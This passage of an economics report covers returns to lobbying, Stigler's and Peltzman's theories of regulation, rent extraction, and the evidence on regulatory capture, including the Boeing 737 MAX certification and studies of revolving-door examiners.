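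This is good evidence about campaign donations, but it doesn't extend easily to lobbying. Interest groups spend much more on lobbying, and few companies do it for enjoyment. Ansolabehere and colleagues also report that 15 large corporations gave $1,611 million to charity in 1998 and only $16 million to campaigns. But some of that charity may have been political spending too, since Bombardini and Trebbi's 2020 review, *Empirical Models of Lobbying*, cites research on corporate philanthropy as a tool for political influence.

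Tullock explained the low spending partly by ethics, since some people dislike rent-seeking and won't do it. He also thought that lobbying becomes less effective at larger scales, and that privileges have to take inefficient forms because voters would object to open payments. A legislature that could not openly pay an industry 1,600 might instead limit imports in a way that gives the industry 300 and costs everyone else 2,000. Firms would then spend little on lobbying, because they could gain only 300, but the harm to the public would still be large.

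The economist Alex Dickson and colleagues point out that if people value each extra unit of gain less than the one before, they will spend less, relative to the money at stake, competing for large rents than for small ones. In their model, contestants can spend more than a small rent is worth but much less than a large rent is worth.

### What a dollar of lobbying returns

The most widely quoted estimate of the return to lobbying comes from the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004, which temporarily let multinational companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of just over 5 per cent instead of 35. *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009) used the companies' audited tax disclosures to compare their tax savings with what they had spent lobbying for the provision. The companies saved more than 220 dollars for each dollar spent, a return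 of 22,000 per cent. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do firms lobby?* (2009), the drug company Eli Lilly spent 8.52 million dollars and gained more than 2 billion.

This calculation credits lobbying with the entire tax saving. That would be right for Eli Lilly only if the law had no chance of passing without the company's money and was certain to pass with it. Raising the law's chances by less than half a percentage point would have been enough for Eli Lilly to recover its 8.52 million. The law helped hundreds of companies, including any that did not lobby, so each company's contribution to its passage was probably small. The savings may also be overstated, since without the law many companies would have left their profits abroad instead of paying the 35 per cent.

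The choice of law also affects the estimate. According to the San Francisco radio station KALW (2012), economists had found it hard to study the return on lobbying until this law, whose benefits were simple enough to measure. Large, clear benefits of this kind exist only when lobbying has succeeded, so the estimate leaves out failed campaigns. If a hundred campaigns cost the same and only eight succeed, each returning 220 dollars per dollar spent, and the rest return nothing, the average return across all hundred is about 18 dollars per dollar spent. Mazza said that nobody knows whether the 22,000 per cent is typical.

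Chen, Gunny and Ramanna (2014) studied the same law in *Return on Political Investment in the American Jobs Creation Act*, using a method intended to separate the effect of lobbying from other differences between firms. Large companies, for example, tend to spend more on lobbying and have more foreign profits. The usual remedy is to find something that affects how much a firm lobbies but is otherwise unrelated to its tax savings, and to use only the differences in lobbying that it explains. They estimated that for the median firm an extra $1 million of lobbying went with about $32 million in tax savings. This is about a seventh of the earlier figure but still very high, and it also comes from a single law that passed.

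Kang (2016), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, avoided this kind of selection by including policies that failed. She collected all 538 energy policies that members of Congress proposed in 2007 and 2008, of which 45 became law. She followed policies rather than bills because a policy can move from one bill to another. A solar tax credit, for example, was in an energy bill that failed and then became law as part of the bank bailout.

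Kang then estimated a model of a contest, related to Tullock's, among four groups: coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewable energy. On average, lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by only 0.05 percentage points, partly because opposing groups cancelled out about a fifth of each other's influence when both lobbied. But a typical policy was worth more than 500 million dollars to a group, so even a tiny change in its chances was valuable. Raising the probability of an 800-million-dollar gain by a tenth of a percentage point is worth 800,000 dollars, and the coal group spent about 292,000 dollars on average on each policy it lobbied on.

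In Kang's 2015 manuscript, the average net return on lobbying is between 137 and 152 per cent, so a dollar spent brings back roughly 2.40 dollars. The confidence intervals are wide, running from about 70 to about 320 per cent. Kang's estimates are lower than the others partly because Kang compares a group's position with what would have happened if it had not lobbied, including how the other groups would have responded. Earlier researchers often assumed that a group that didn't lobby would get nothing. In one study of grants that Congress earmarks for particular universities, they assumed that a university without lobbyists would receive none.

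Kang's estimate is probably the best guide to a typical case, though it covers one industry in one Congress. It only partly resolves the puzzle, since a return of over 130 per cent should attract more money. Kang suggests that only certain firms may have access to politicians, or that groups have trouble organizing, as Olson argued. She also takes the list of proposals as given, although some lobbying may affect what members of Congress propose. A company that prevented anyone from introducing a carbon tax might have earned more than any of the four groups, but the tax would not be among the 538 proposals on her list.

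## Why would an industry want to be regulated?

In the early 1970s American truckers lobbied to keep the federal rules that controlled who could carry freight and at what price. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and that its main purpose is to benefit that industry. He thought exceptions, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, were rare. Most economists had assumed until then that governments regulate industries to protect the public.

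### What the state can offer

The state can lawfully compel people, which no firm can do. Stigler lists four ways in which an industry can profit from this power.

| Favour | How it helps the industry | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidy | Pays it directly | Airlines had received $1.5 billion in air mail subsidies by 1968, even if they carried no mail |
| Control of entry | Keeps out new rivals | The Civil Aeronautics Board had not let in a single new major airline since 1938 |
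| Control of substitutes and complements | Weakens competing products and promotes those that people use alongside its own | Butter producers want less margarine and more bread |
| Price-fixing | Stops its firms from undercutting each other | The law forbade banks to pay interest on ordinary current accounts |

An industry often prefers control of entry to a cash subsidy, because the subsidy attracts newcomers. Suppose anyone may sell the product in the monopoly example, which costs 20 a unit to make, and the government pays sellers 10 a unit. Competition pushes the price down from 20 to 10, and the firms earn no more than before. Stigler uses this reasoning to explain why oil refiners wanted import quotas, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year, when $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the refiners. They would have had to share the cash with every new refinery. An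 industry that newcomers can't easily join has less reason to avoid cash.

The number of licensed interstate trucking companies fell from 27,531 in 1943 to 15,923 in 1959, even though freight grew enormously. But control of entry may not be enough. A trucking company could add trucks under its existing licence, so truckers also needed the government to fix prices. Rasmusen (1991) points out that Stigler doesn't explain which of the four favours an industry will get, and the comparison of cash with quotas is about as close as he comes.

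A regulated industry also has to accept terms that a private cartel would not. Small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, so the smallest refineries got import quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of the oil they used and the largest got 3.8 per cent. Hearings cause delays, and outsiders can influence decisions, such as towns that want to keep an unprofitable railway line. Stigler treated these as drawbacks that an industry weighs before seeking regulation.

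### How parties supply it

Since an industry usually gains less from a favour than everyone else loses, an informed public would reject the oil quotas in a direct vote. But voters rarely decide single policies. They choose a representative every few years to decide hundreds of matters, and few voters have enough at stake in any one matter to study it. A representative who refuses favours to ten large industries makes ten determined opponents. The people who dislike oil quotas, farm subsidies and unnecessary navy shipyards are more numerous, but they don't vote as a group.

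In return, the industry gives the party votes and resources, including campaign contributions, executives who run fund-raising committees, and jobs for party workers. Stigler also suspected that legislators received much of their payment through their private businesses, and he thought this was why so many of them were lawyers. A company can hire a congressman's law firm without attracting attention, but it would have to bribe a congressman who was a doctor. If Stigler was right, the small campaign contributions that puzzled Tullock were only part of what industries gave, though Stigler had no figures for the rest. Competition limits what a party can demand, because voters can replace one that demands too much.

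### Trucks and barbers

Stigler tested the theory on two kinds of state regulation. By the early 1930s every state limited the size and weight of trucks, which were taking short-distance freight from the railways. The railways' influence was obvious in Texas and Louisiana, which let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

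To look for a general pattern, he ran a regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with each of several factors when the others stay the same. He expected higher limits where farmers owned more trucks per 1,000 farm workers, where railways carried freight longer average distances that trucks couldn't match, and where a larger share of roads had a good surface that heavy trucks would damage less.

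For four-wheel trucks, all three factors worked as he expected and explained half of the variation in weight limits among 48 states. An extra 100 miles of average rail haul was associated with a weight limit about 2,900 pounds higher. For six-wheel trucks, the factors explained only a quarter of the variation, and the estimate for road quality was too imprecise to tell apart from zero, although he calls all three factors significant.

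The other test concerned occupational licences, which keep newcomers out. He expected states to license an occupation earlier where it was larger and where more of its members lived in big cities, since that makes organizing easier. Separate regressions for 11 occupations, from barbers to dentists, gave 22 estimates. He counted nine as statistically significant, all in the expected direction, but two of these miss the usual 5 per cent standard. The two factors explained a third of the variation in when states introduced licensing for veterinarians, the best case, and less than 1 per cent for embalmers. He called these results "not robust".

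A comparison of licensed and unlicensed professions fit the theory better. About 40 per cent of people in the licensed professions worked for an employer, compared with almost 90 per cent in the unlicensed ones. Employers have good reason to oppose a licence that raises the wages they pay, whereas each customer of a barber or dentist loses too little to bother opposing one.

Economists today would ask for much more evidence, because the results also fit the view that regulation serves the public. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, repeat an objection by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter. Sparsely populated states have long rail hauls, but heavy trucks also endanger fewer people there, so these states might set high weight limits even if the railways had no influence. The states where an occupation has the most customers to protect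 might also be the first to license it.

The earlier study that had done most to make economists doubt regulation contained an error. In 1962 Stigler and Claire Friedland compared electricity prices in states with and without regulation and found a difference of less than 5 per cent. Sam Peltzman, Stigler's colleague at Chicago, later reran the main regressions on the original data and described the results in Chicago Booth Review (1993). Stigler and Friedland had miscoded the variable for regulation. Once Peltzman corrected it, regulation appeared to lower prices by about a fourth, although the estimate was still statistically weak. The public-interest view would have predicted a price cut of that size.

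### Votes from both sides

Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, had already extended the theory to allow for such a result. In Stigler's version, one group wins at everyone else's expense. Peltzman noticed that a politician who gives producers everything they want loses votes unnecessarily, since consumers will punish high prices and producers will barely notice a small price cut. In this report's terms, the politician is also an optimizer, and the measure is political support.

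Let M be the politician's support, p the price and π the industry's profit, which depends on the price through the function f(p). Support falls as the price rises and rises with profit. The politician does best where

−M_p = M_π × f_p

The left side is the support that consumers withdraw when the price rises by one unit. On the right, f_p is the extra profit from that increase, and M_π is the support gained per unit of profit. At the monopoly price, f_p is zero because a small further increase adds no profit. The right side is then zero, but consumers still object to the high price, so the politician gains support by lowering it.

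On a graph of profit against price, profit forms a hill that starts at zero at the competitive price and peaks at the monopoly price. Other curves each join the combinations of price and profit that give the politician equal support. They slope upwards because a higher price loses votes that only higher profit can replace, and curves further up and to the left represent more support. The highest curve the politician can reach touches the hill between the competitive and monopoly prices.

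Suppose, in the monopoly example, that each unit of profit wins the politician w times as much support as a unit of buyers' surplus, which is a simpler assumption than Peltzman's. The condition then becomes w(120 − 2p) = 100 − p.

| w | Price | Profit | Buyers' surplus | Deadweight loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 3,200 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 40 | 1,200 | 1,800 | 200 |
| 2.5 | 50 | 1,500 | 1,250 | 450 |
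| Buyers don't count | 60 | 1,600 | 800 | 800 |

Lowering the price from the monopoly level of 60 to 50 costs the firm only 100 and gives buyers 450. Even a politician who strongly favours the industry will therefore set the price below the monopoly level, so an industry gets less from a government-run cartel than from a perfect private one.

The same politician would raise the price to 40 in a competitive industry and lower it to 40 in a monopoly. Regulation could then make trucking more expensive and electricity cheaper, as the corrected estimate suggests it did, even if the politicians' motives were the same. Politicians would gain little by regulating an industry whose price is already near 40. Peltzman thinks this may help explain why governments regulated both natural monopolies, such as railways and telephones, and competitive trades, such as taxis and barbers, but he admits it doesn't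 explain why they left so many competitive shops and factories unregulated.

The model also predicts that regulation will favour producers more in depressions and consumers more in booms, because the politician spreads losses and gains over both groups. The winning group may include some customers. A regulator can raise most passengers' fares and use part of the money to keep fares low for a group that would otherwise cause trouble. A politician would therefore choose what Stigler's account treated as outside interference. Stigler eventually accepted this broader version.

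### Waste as a brake

The economist Gary Becker published a related model in 1983 that centres on pressure groups instead of a politician. One group receives a subsidy and another pays for it, and they compete by spending on political pressure, much as in Tullock's contest. Deadweight loss affects how much each side spends.

The monopoly example shows why. As the price goes up, each further increase costs buyers more for every unit the firm gains.

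| Price increase | Buyers lose | Firm gains |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 21 | 79.5 | 79 |
| 40 to 41 | 59.5 | 39 |
| 50 to 51 | 49.5 | 19 |
| 59 to 60 | 40.5 | 1 |

The firm would lobby hard for the first increase and hardly at all for the last, while the buyers' reason to resist would fall only by half. Rising waste therefore weakens the winners' incentive to lobby relative to the losers' incentive to resist, which limits how large a transfer can get. The same effect favours less wasteful methods of transfer. In the contest from the previous section, with both sides organized, the industry had a 40 per cent chance of gaining 1,600 when buyers stood to lose 2,400. If a different method gave the industry the same 1,600 while buyers lost only 1,600, its chance would rise to 50 per cent.

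Governments may also correct market failures because the people who gain have more to fight for than those who lose, as when a limit on pollution is worth 500 to the people downwind and costs a factory 200. Efficiency also has a drawback, since a tax that wastes less provokes less resistance and so can grow larger. Becker and Mulligan, in *Accounting for the Growth of Government*, list more efficient taxes as one possible reason governments grew so much in the twentieth century.

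Tullock thought the opposite, that privileges take wasteful forms because voters would object to open payments. Who is right depends on whether the losers notice what they lose. If a thousand buyers never organize, a tariff that costs each of them 3 instead of 2.40 will meet almost no more resistance, so Becker's limit on waste will have little effect. The oil quotas cost consumers twice what they were worth to refiners, yet they lasted for years. They could still fit Becker's argument if cash would have gone mostly to new refineries, because a payment large enough to satisfy the existing ones might have cost even more.

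### Paying to be left alone

In all these models, the industry pays for something it wants. McChesney's *Rent Extraction and Rent Creation in the Economic Theory of Regulation* (1987) describes the opposite case, in which a politician can threaten an industry with a harmful rule and collect payment for dropping it. Sidak's *The Petty Larceny of the Police Power* summarizes the argument as officials taking a share of the wealth they refrain from seizing.

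Suppose a politician proposes to cap the monopolist's price at 40, which would cut its profit from 1,600 to 1,200. The firm should be willing to pay up to 400 to stop the bill. If it pays 200 and the politician withdraws the bill, the firm has spent 200 just to keep the profit it already had. Buyers lose the 1,000 of extra surplus that the cap would have given them, and few will know they could have had it. The threat works best against firms whose money is tied up in things they can't move, such as mines and power stations.

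This kind of payment is hard to detect because no new law is passed when it succeeds. Studies of votes in Congress would find nothing whether or not anyone made such payments. More direct evidence comes from rules that officials do impose. Andrei Shleifer, who took part in a project on the regulation of small firms entering markets around the world, recalls in *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, a collection by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues (2021), that one reason for these rules was clearly to let politicians take bribes for exemptions.

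A review from the Independent Institute, a research organization, raises a good objection to McChesney's theory. If a politician who favours gun control threatens stricter laws, gun owners will send their money to politicians who oppose those laws, so it isn't clear why anyone would make the threat. The theory works more easily where the person who makes the threat also collects the money, as an official with power over permits can.

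### Deregulation and unwanted rules

Trucking and airlines looked like the best cases for Stigler's theory. Ginsburg (1999) reports in *A New Economic Theory of Regulation* that some researchers saw no plausible market failure to justify regulating either industry. Tullock warned in *Achieving Deregulation* (1978) that reform is very difficult when the likely losers have not been compensated, and gave truckers as an example. Yet by the early 1980s Congress had removed most federal controls on entry and prices in both industries. According to Moot (2004), the political scientists Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk concluded that the wave of deregulation restored confidence in the American system of government.

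Peltzman saw part of this firsthand, as he describes in his essay for Lancieri and colleagues. In 1971 he was on a government committee that planned to deregulate railways and trucking. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, told the committee to stop because most House members had truckers and a branch of the truckers' union in their districts. A few years later, as president, Ford made transport deregulation the top priority of his economic advisers, and within five years everything on the committee's list had become law.

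Peltzman argues that the old system had become too expensive to keep. Inflation was so high that politicians welcomed the chance to lower prices in any large industry, and the government was covering billions of dollars in railway losses. This explains the deregulation of railways better than that of trucking, because truckers were still profiting from regulation when they lost it. He concedes that economists still lack a good theory of when regulation begins and ends, and defends Stigler's theory mainly as an account of how agencies behave while regulation is in place.

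A decade after the federal reform, truckers still captured most state regulators and kept their monopoly rents. *The economic theory of regulation and trucking deregulation* (Teske, Best and Mintrom, 1994) used data from all 50 states and found that the rules for freight carried within a state had changed little. These results support Stigler's view of how regulation operates, but they do not explain the federal defeat.

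Rules on health, safety and the environment are a bigger problem for the theory, because the industries concerned often fought them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who headed the White House office that reviews federal regulations from 2009 to 2012, says in Lancieri and colleagues' work that Stigler's general claim is simply false. In 2014, for example, the government required rear-view cameras in new cars, at a projected cost of more than $600 million a year, over carmakers' strenuous opposition. Carpenter adds that established drug companies fought the laws of 1938 and 1962 that tightened the approval of medicines, even though they stood to benefit most from keeping newcomers out.

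Carpenter also rejects the way Stigler inferred purposes from effects. An unbiased regulator will have more data on old firms than on new ones, so it may reasonably approve the old firms' products faster. This gives the old firms an advantage even though nobody designed the rule for that purpose.

Defenders of the theory reply that an industry can oppose a rule and still shape it once it is unavoidable. Susan Dudley, who held the same White House post before Sunstein, suggests that this is why carmakers endorsed stricter fuel-economy standards in 2009. A single national standard spared them a different one in each state and put foreign competitors at a disadvantage. But defenders who argue this way are no longer claiming that the industry acquired the rule. Carrigan and Coglianese think it would be unfair to hold Stigler to his boldest sentence, since he also wrote that large industries don't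 always get what they want. Among other things, they criticize him for treating legislators and agency officials as if they had the same incentives and for ignoring officials who believe in their agency's mission.

Sunstein would mostly agree with Stigler if Stigler had written "in some important cases" instead of "as a rule". The number of such cases is still unknown, because neither the rules Sunstein picked from his own time in government nor Stigler's examples of trucks and barbers are a random sample of regulation.

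## How is a regulator captured, and how can anyone tell?

Legislators usually leave the details of a law to an agency, whose staff decide which bank needs a warning, which aircraft is safe to fly and what a power company may charge. An industry that failed to get its way in the legislature can therefore try again with the agency.

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railways. He expected the commission to satisfy the public's demand for supervision while supervising very little, and to favour the railways more as it aged. "The part of wisdom is not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it," he wrote. Scholars have often quoted this letter as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out in *Preventing Regulatory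 Capture* (2014) that it shows only what one interested observer predicted. An industry can capture its regulator in several ways, and some leave much better evidence than others.

### Favours and threats

The simplest way to capture a regulator is to give its officials something they want. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, many commentators blamed the Minerals Management Service, the agency that regulated offshore drilling. Some of its inspectors had socialized with managers of the companies they inspected, and the agency had deferred to the industry on safety. Carpenter and Moss consider capture plausible here but warn that this is far from proof. An inspector who goes to a company's parties may still inspect its rigs properly, and an agency can miss a danger because its staff are too few or poorly trained.

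A company can also influence a regulator by making its officials' work harder. Suppose an agency has the budget to fight two lawsuits a year and a large company promises to challenge every rule it issues. The agency may soften its rules even if nobody there wants to help the company. *Harnessing Industry Influence* (Tai, 2019) lists the threat of a court challenge among the main channels of influence, alongside contacts and the revolving door (the movement of staff between a regulator and the firms it regulates). Carpenter and Moss distinguish such threats from implicit bribes, because the official would have preferred to serve the public and gains only relief from the pressure.

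This is the reverse of McChesney's case, in which politicians threaten firms. A company doesn't have to carry out a threat that works, so threats can cost it very little, which may be one more reason firms spend so little on politics. The political scientists Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer argued in 2005 that corporate political spending can itself signal to agencies that a company is ready to fight.

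### The price of silence

Bribes are most useful when an official knows something the legislature doesn't. In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, Laffont and Tirole (1991) worked out how a legislature should respond if it knows its agency might hide information. A simplified version with invented numbers shows the reasoning.

Congress hires a firm to build a dam that is equally likely to cost 90 million or 100 million, and only the firm knows which. Its managers can also cut the cost through extra effort. To encourage them, Congress lets the firm keep a share b of any saving below 100 million. But if the cost was 90 million all along, the firm can present the difference as a saving and keep 10b million without any extra effort, which is an economic rent. A larger b makes managers work harder but also increases the rent.

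Now Congress appoints a supervisor, who has an even chance of finding proof of the firm's cost. With proof, Congress can set a fixed price that leaves the firm no rent and lets it keep all further savings. The supervisor can't forge proof, but can hide it by claiming to have found nothing. A firm with a cost of 90 million would pay up to 10b million for that silence. Congress must therefore reward the supervisor with at least 10b million for proving that the cost is low, or the firm can outbid it.

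Suppose that cutting the cost by e million takes effort that the managers value at e²/40 million. They will then cut it by 20b million, and the saving net of their effort is 20b − 10b² million. When the supervisor finds proof, b is in effect 1 and the net saving is 10 million. Congress's expected saving, in millions, is

with an honest supervisor: 5 + ½(20b − 10b² − 5b)

with a supervisor who would take a bribe: 5 + ½(20b − 10b² − 5b) − 2.5b

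The 5b is the expected rent when there is no proof, and the 2.5b is the expected reward, because the supervisor proves the cost is low one time in four.

| Share the firm keeps (b) | Largest bribe | Expected saving, honest supervisor | Expected saving, bribable supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7.50 | 5.00 |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 7.81 | 5.94 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 7.50 | 6.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Congress does best with a share of 0.75 if the supervisor is honest and 0.5 if not. With the lower share, the managers cut costs by 10 million instead of 15 million, so the risk of capture costs the public money even though nobody pays a bribe.

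Laffont and Tirole similarly find that, generally, the best response to possible capture is to reduce what interest groups have at stake in regulation, including by giving regulated firms weaker incentives. They also conclude that a group has more power when it benefits from inefficient regulation, by which they mean a wide gap between what the industry knows and what Congress knows. If the dam could cost only 99 or 100 million, that gap would be small, and the largest bribe, b million, would hardly be worth offering.

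The model assumes that Congress wants to serve the public, knows the odds and can reward officials for unwelcome findings. Real agencies often reward other things. The US patent office, for example, pays its examiners bonuses for output.

### Boeing and its regulator

In the model, the supervisor finds the proof independently. Real regulators often have to ask the industry for information, because its engineers know the product best and the agency could not afford to hire enough of them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, even lets some manufacturers' employees approve parts of the certification work on its behalf.

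Boeing's 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in 2017, had new software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down without action by the pilots. It relied on a single sensor at a time. The FAA had delegated much of the safety approval to Boeing, including the assessment that covered MCAS. During development, Boeing made the software more powerful and extended it to low speeds. The FAA group that decided what pilots had to learn did not know about the low-speed change and left MCAS out of its report, so the pilots' manuals left it out too. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

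Boeing had a strong reason to keep training requirements light, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulator training. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group about MCAS. A jury later acquitted the only one of them who stood trial.

Deceiving a regulator is different from capturing it, since an official who has been lied to may still want to serve the public. But in its 2020 report on the crashes, the House transport committee also found problems that deception doesn't explain. FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of responding employees who did approval work for the FAA reported undue pressure. These employees were in much the same position as the supervisor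 in the model, except that the firm also paid their salaries.

### Jobs after government

Officials who hope for a job in the industry they regulate have a reason to please it even without a bribe. People usually suspect these officials of going easy on firms that might hire them. This is hard to test, because an official who seems lenient may have been assigned better-behaved firms.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compares how state and federal examiners rate the same American banks. Since the mid-1990s, they have taken turns inspecting many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months, and rating them from 1 (sound) to 5 (in serious trouble). The schedule doesn't depend on a bank's condition, so state and federal examiners should downgrade these banks about equally often if they apply the rules in the same way. But federal examiners made 62 per cent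 of the downgrades between 1996 and 2010, and 73 per cent at banks that belonged to the Federal Reserve System. State examiners made more of the upgrades.

The leniency probably did harm. States where more banks failed had larger gaps between federal and state ratings, and banks whose gap was larger by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) were about 40 per cent more likely to get into severe distress later. Agarwal and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the leniency caused the harm.

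State examiners were most lenient when the local economy was weak. The gap was about 50 per cent larger where unemployment was one standard deviation higher. It was smaller in states that spent more on training, and had no clear relationship with measures of state corruption. States whose examiners more often moved to jobs in finance were less lenient, so the revolving door seemed to have the opposite effect from the one usually suspected.

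Agarwal and colleagues treat this last result as evidence against the revolving-door explanation. But they use the same number, the share of examiners who moved into finance, to measure examiners' skill. If skilled examiners are both stricter and more likely to be hired by banks, a modest bias towards future employers might not show up in the state averages. Comparing states also can't identify an examiner who is strict with most banks but lenient with one.

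*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) links over a million American patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. Overall, 63 per cent of the applications succeeded. Examiners who later left for a law firm were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points more likely to grant patents to the firm that hired them. The lower figure comes from comparing each examiner's decisions across firms and adjusting for how often each firm's applications succeed with other examiners.

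Tabakovic and Wollmann offer several pieces of evidence against the possibility that examiners favoured their future employers because those firms sent in good applications. The patent office assigns applications within each technical group more or less at random. Examiners were also lenient towards firms that didn't hire them but had offices in the same postal area as the one that did, as if they might want jobs there later, and they were more lenient in years when firms were hiring. Examiners who later left also favoured firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working, while examiners who stayed did not. Patents granted to future employers received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that the extra patents were weaker.

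This is strong evidence that job prospects affect decisions. It doesn't show that any firm asked for special treatment, and Tabakovic and Wollmann say that unspoken understandings or social norms would produce the same pattern. The examiners they studied were also mostly junior staff who made many small decisions with little supervision.

Officials can also sell their connections after they leave government. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When that senator left office, the lobbyists' revenue fell by 24 per cent, immediately and for years afterwards. The average loss was $177,000, according to the London School of Economics summary *Putting a price on the value of Washington political connections*. A senator's departure doesn't change what a lobbyist knows about tax law, so clients must have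 been paying for access. But we can infer little from this about whether the lobbyists had done favours for anyone while they worked in the Senate.

### When employers want tough regulators

The prospect of a job in the industry can also make officials work harder. The economist Yeon-Koo Che argued in 1995 that a regulator who hopes for such a job has a reason to build expertise, which benefits the public in the meantime. He therefore concluded that a government may do better to tolerate some collusion between officials and firms than to eliminate it.

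Some later evidence supports him. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite research by Ed deHaan and colleagues on lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the law in American financial markets. Law firms that defend companies against the SEC tended to hire its harsher prosecutors, presumably because the skill that wins cases against companies is also useful in defending them. Prosecutors who want such jobs therefore have a reason to be tough.

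Evaluators can be lenient towards one firm and still be tough in general. Elisabeth Kempf studied credit rating analysts, who work for private companies but, like regulators, judge firms that may hire them. Analysts who later joined a firm they had rated gave it slightly better ratings, but as a group they were more accurate than their colleagues. An agency that banned such moves might remove a bias but lose its best staff. Tabakovic and Wollmann raise the same worry and do not recommend restrictions based on their results alone.

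The effect also seems to vary by agency. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) contrasts the patent office with the SEC, where the concern in research on division heads is that they bring the industry's way of thinking with them.

### Shared outlook

The legal scholar James Kwak calls this last kind of influence cultural capture. Regulators come to see the industry's problems as the industry does, without any bribe or job offer. According to ProMarket, Kwak argues that regulators are more likely to accept a position from people they see as members of their own group, people they see as having higher status, and people they know socially. Before the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, for example, a junior bank supervisor might have had the same degree as the bankers across the table, earned a fraction of their pay and assumed that they understood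 the new products better. If they persuaded him that lighter rules were good for the public, he would have sincerely supported those rules.

Support for lighter rules doesn't prove capture, because honest people also favour them for other reasons. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, says the hard part was telling cultural capture apart from ideology. He later conceded, in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), that he couldn't prove cultural capture happens, since every regulatory decision has more than enough causes to explain it and nobody collects data on how many regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children.

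Carpenter and Moss think cultural capture is becoming more important, and they expect it to weaken rules more often than it creates barriers to newcomers. A whole industry can argue together that regulation is excessive, whereas a barrier benefits some firms at the expense of others.

### A standard of proof

Carpenter and Moss think people diagnose capture far too easily. Nearly every regulation makes someone better off, so anyone who looks for winners, as Stigler did, will find them. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noted that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to a limit on cotton dust once they had met it, and he presumed they valued the limit as a barrier to new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, the difficulty of changing any American rule, or broad public support could explain the limit's survival equally well.

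They define capture as regulation that the industry's own intent and action consistently or repeatedly direct away from the public interest and towards its own. A claim of capture should therefore do three things:

- define the public interest in a way that others could show to be wrong
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest
- show that the industry intended this and acted on it, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

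The public interest is difficult to define because people disagree about what it is. Carpenter and Moss mention repeated democratic votes and welfare economics calculations as possible measures, without choosing between them. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the laws that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. This is practical, but it can't detect capture if the industry captured Congress first.

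Most claims of capture fail on the third requirement, evidence of the industry's intent and action. Carpenter and Moss think the closest American case to full proof is the Civil Aeronautics Board's control of entry to the airline industry. In 1975 a Justice Department official told a Senate committee that regulators had generally used their discretion to favour the industries they were supposed to control. Even in the airline case, Carpenter and Moss find that evidence elusive.

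The patent study provides good evidence on the first two points. The law defines which inventions deserve a patent, and examiners approved weaker ones when a future employer of theirs applied. But nobody has shown that the law firms set out to cause this. The bank study also finds a shift away from the rules, but the main reason appears to be examiners' concern for the local economy. For the 737 MAX, evidence of intent and action is unusually good, because Boeing admitted the deception. It is harder to show that the company repeatedly skewed the FAA's decisions, and the best evidence is that FAA managers sometimes overruled their own experts.

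Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real cases, since firms rarely write down such intentions, but they think false diagnoses are more common. Cultural capture, in which regulators absorb an industry's outlook, counts under their standard only if the industry tried to bring it about, though the public may lose just as much either way.

Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, the industry's influence makes a regulation less useful, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a new policy and agency. Stigler's followers usually had the strong kind in mind and recommended deregulation. But many recent complaints, including those about offshore drilling, concern what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which an industry gets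 rules weakened or left unenforced. Deregulation in those cases would give the industry more of what it wanted.

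## What decides whether talent goes into production or into the rules?

The lawyers, lobbyists and former officials who help an industry get its way could have done other work, and some societies lose far more of that work than others. To explain the difference, Baumol (1990) proposed in *Entrepreneurship* that societies vary less in how many enterprising people they have than in how those people divide their efforts between productive, unproductive and destructive work.

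Baumol defines entrepreneurs as people who find inventive ways to gain wealth, power or prestige, which includes medieval raiders as well as factory owners. Productive work adds to the economy's output. Unproductive work, which includes most rent-seeking, mainly moves existing wealth to whoever does it, while destructive work, such as raiding, leaves society poorer. The unproductive and destructive categories overlap because rent-seeking also makes society poorer by using up effort that could have produced something. Minniti, Naudé and Stam (2023), in *Is Productive Entrepreneurship Getting Scarcer?*, report a proposal to merge the two into a single "nonproductive" category.

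According to Baumol, the division depends heavily on the "rules of the game", meaning the laws and customs that determine how well each kind of work pays. Governments can therefore influence the division by changing what pays, even though they don't know how to make people more enterprising.

### Splitting one person's effort

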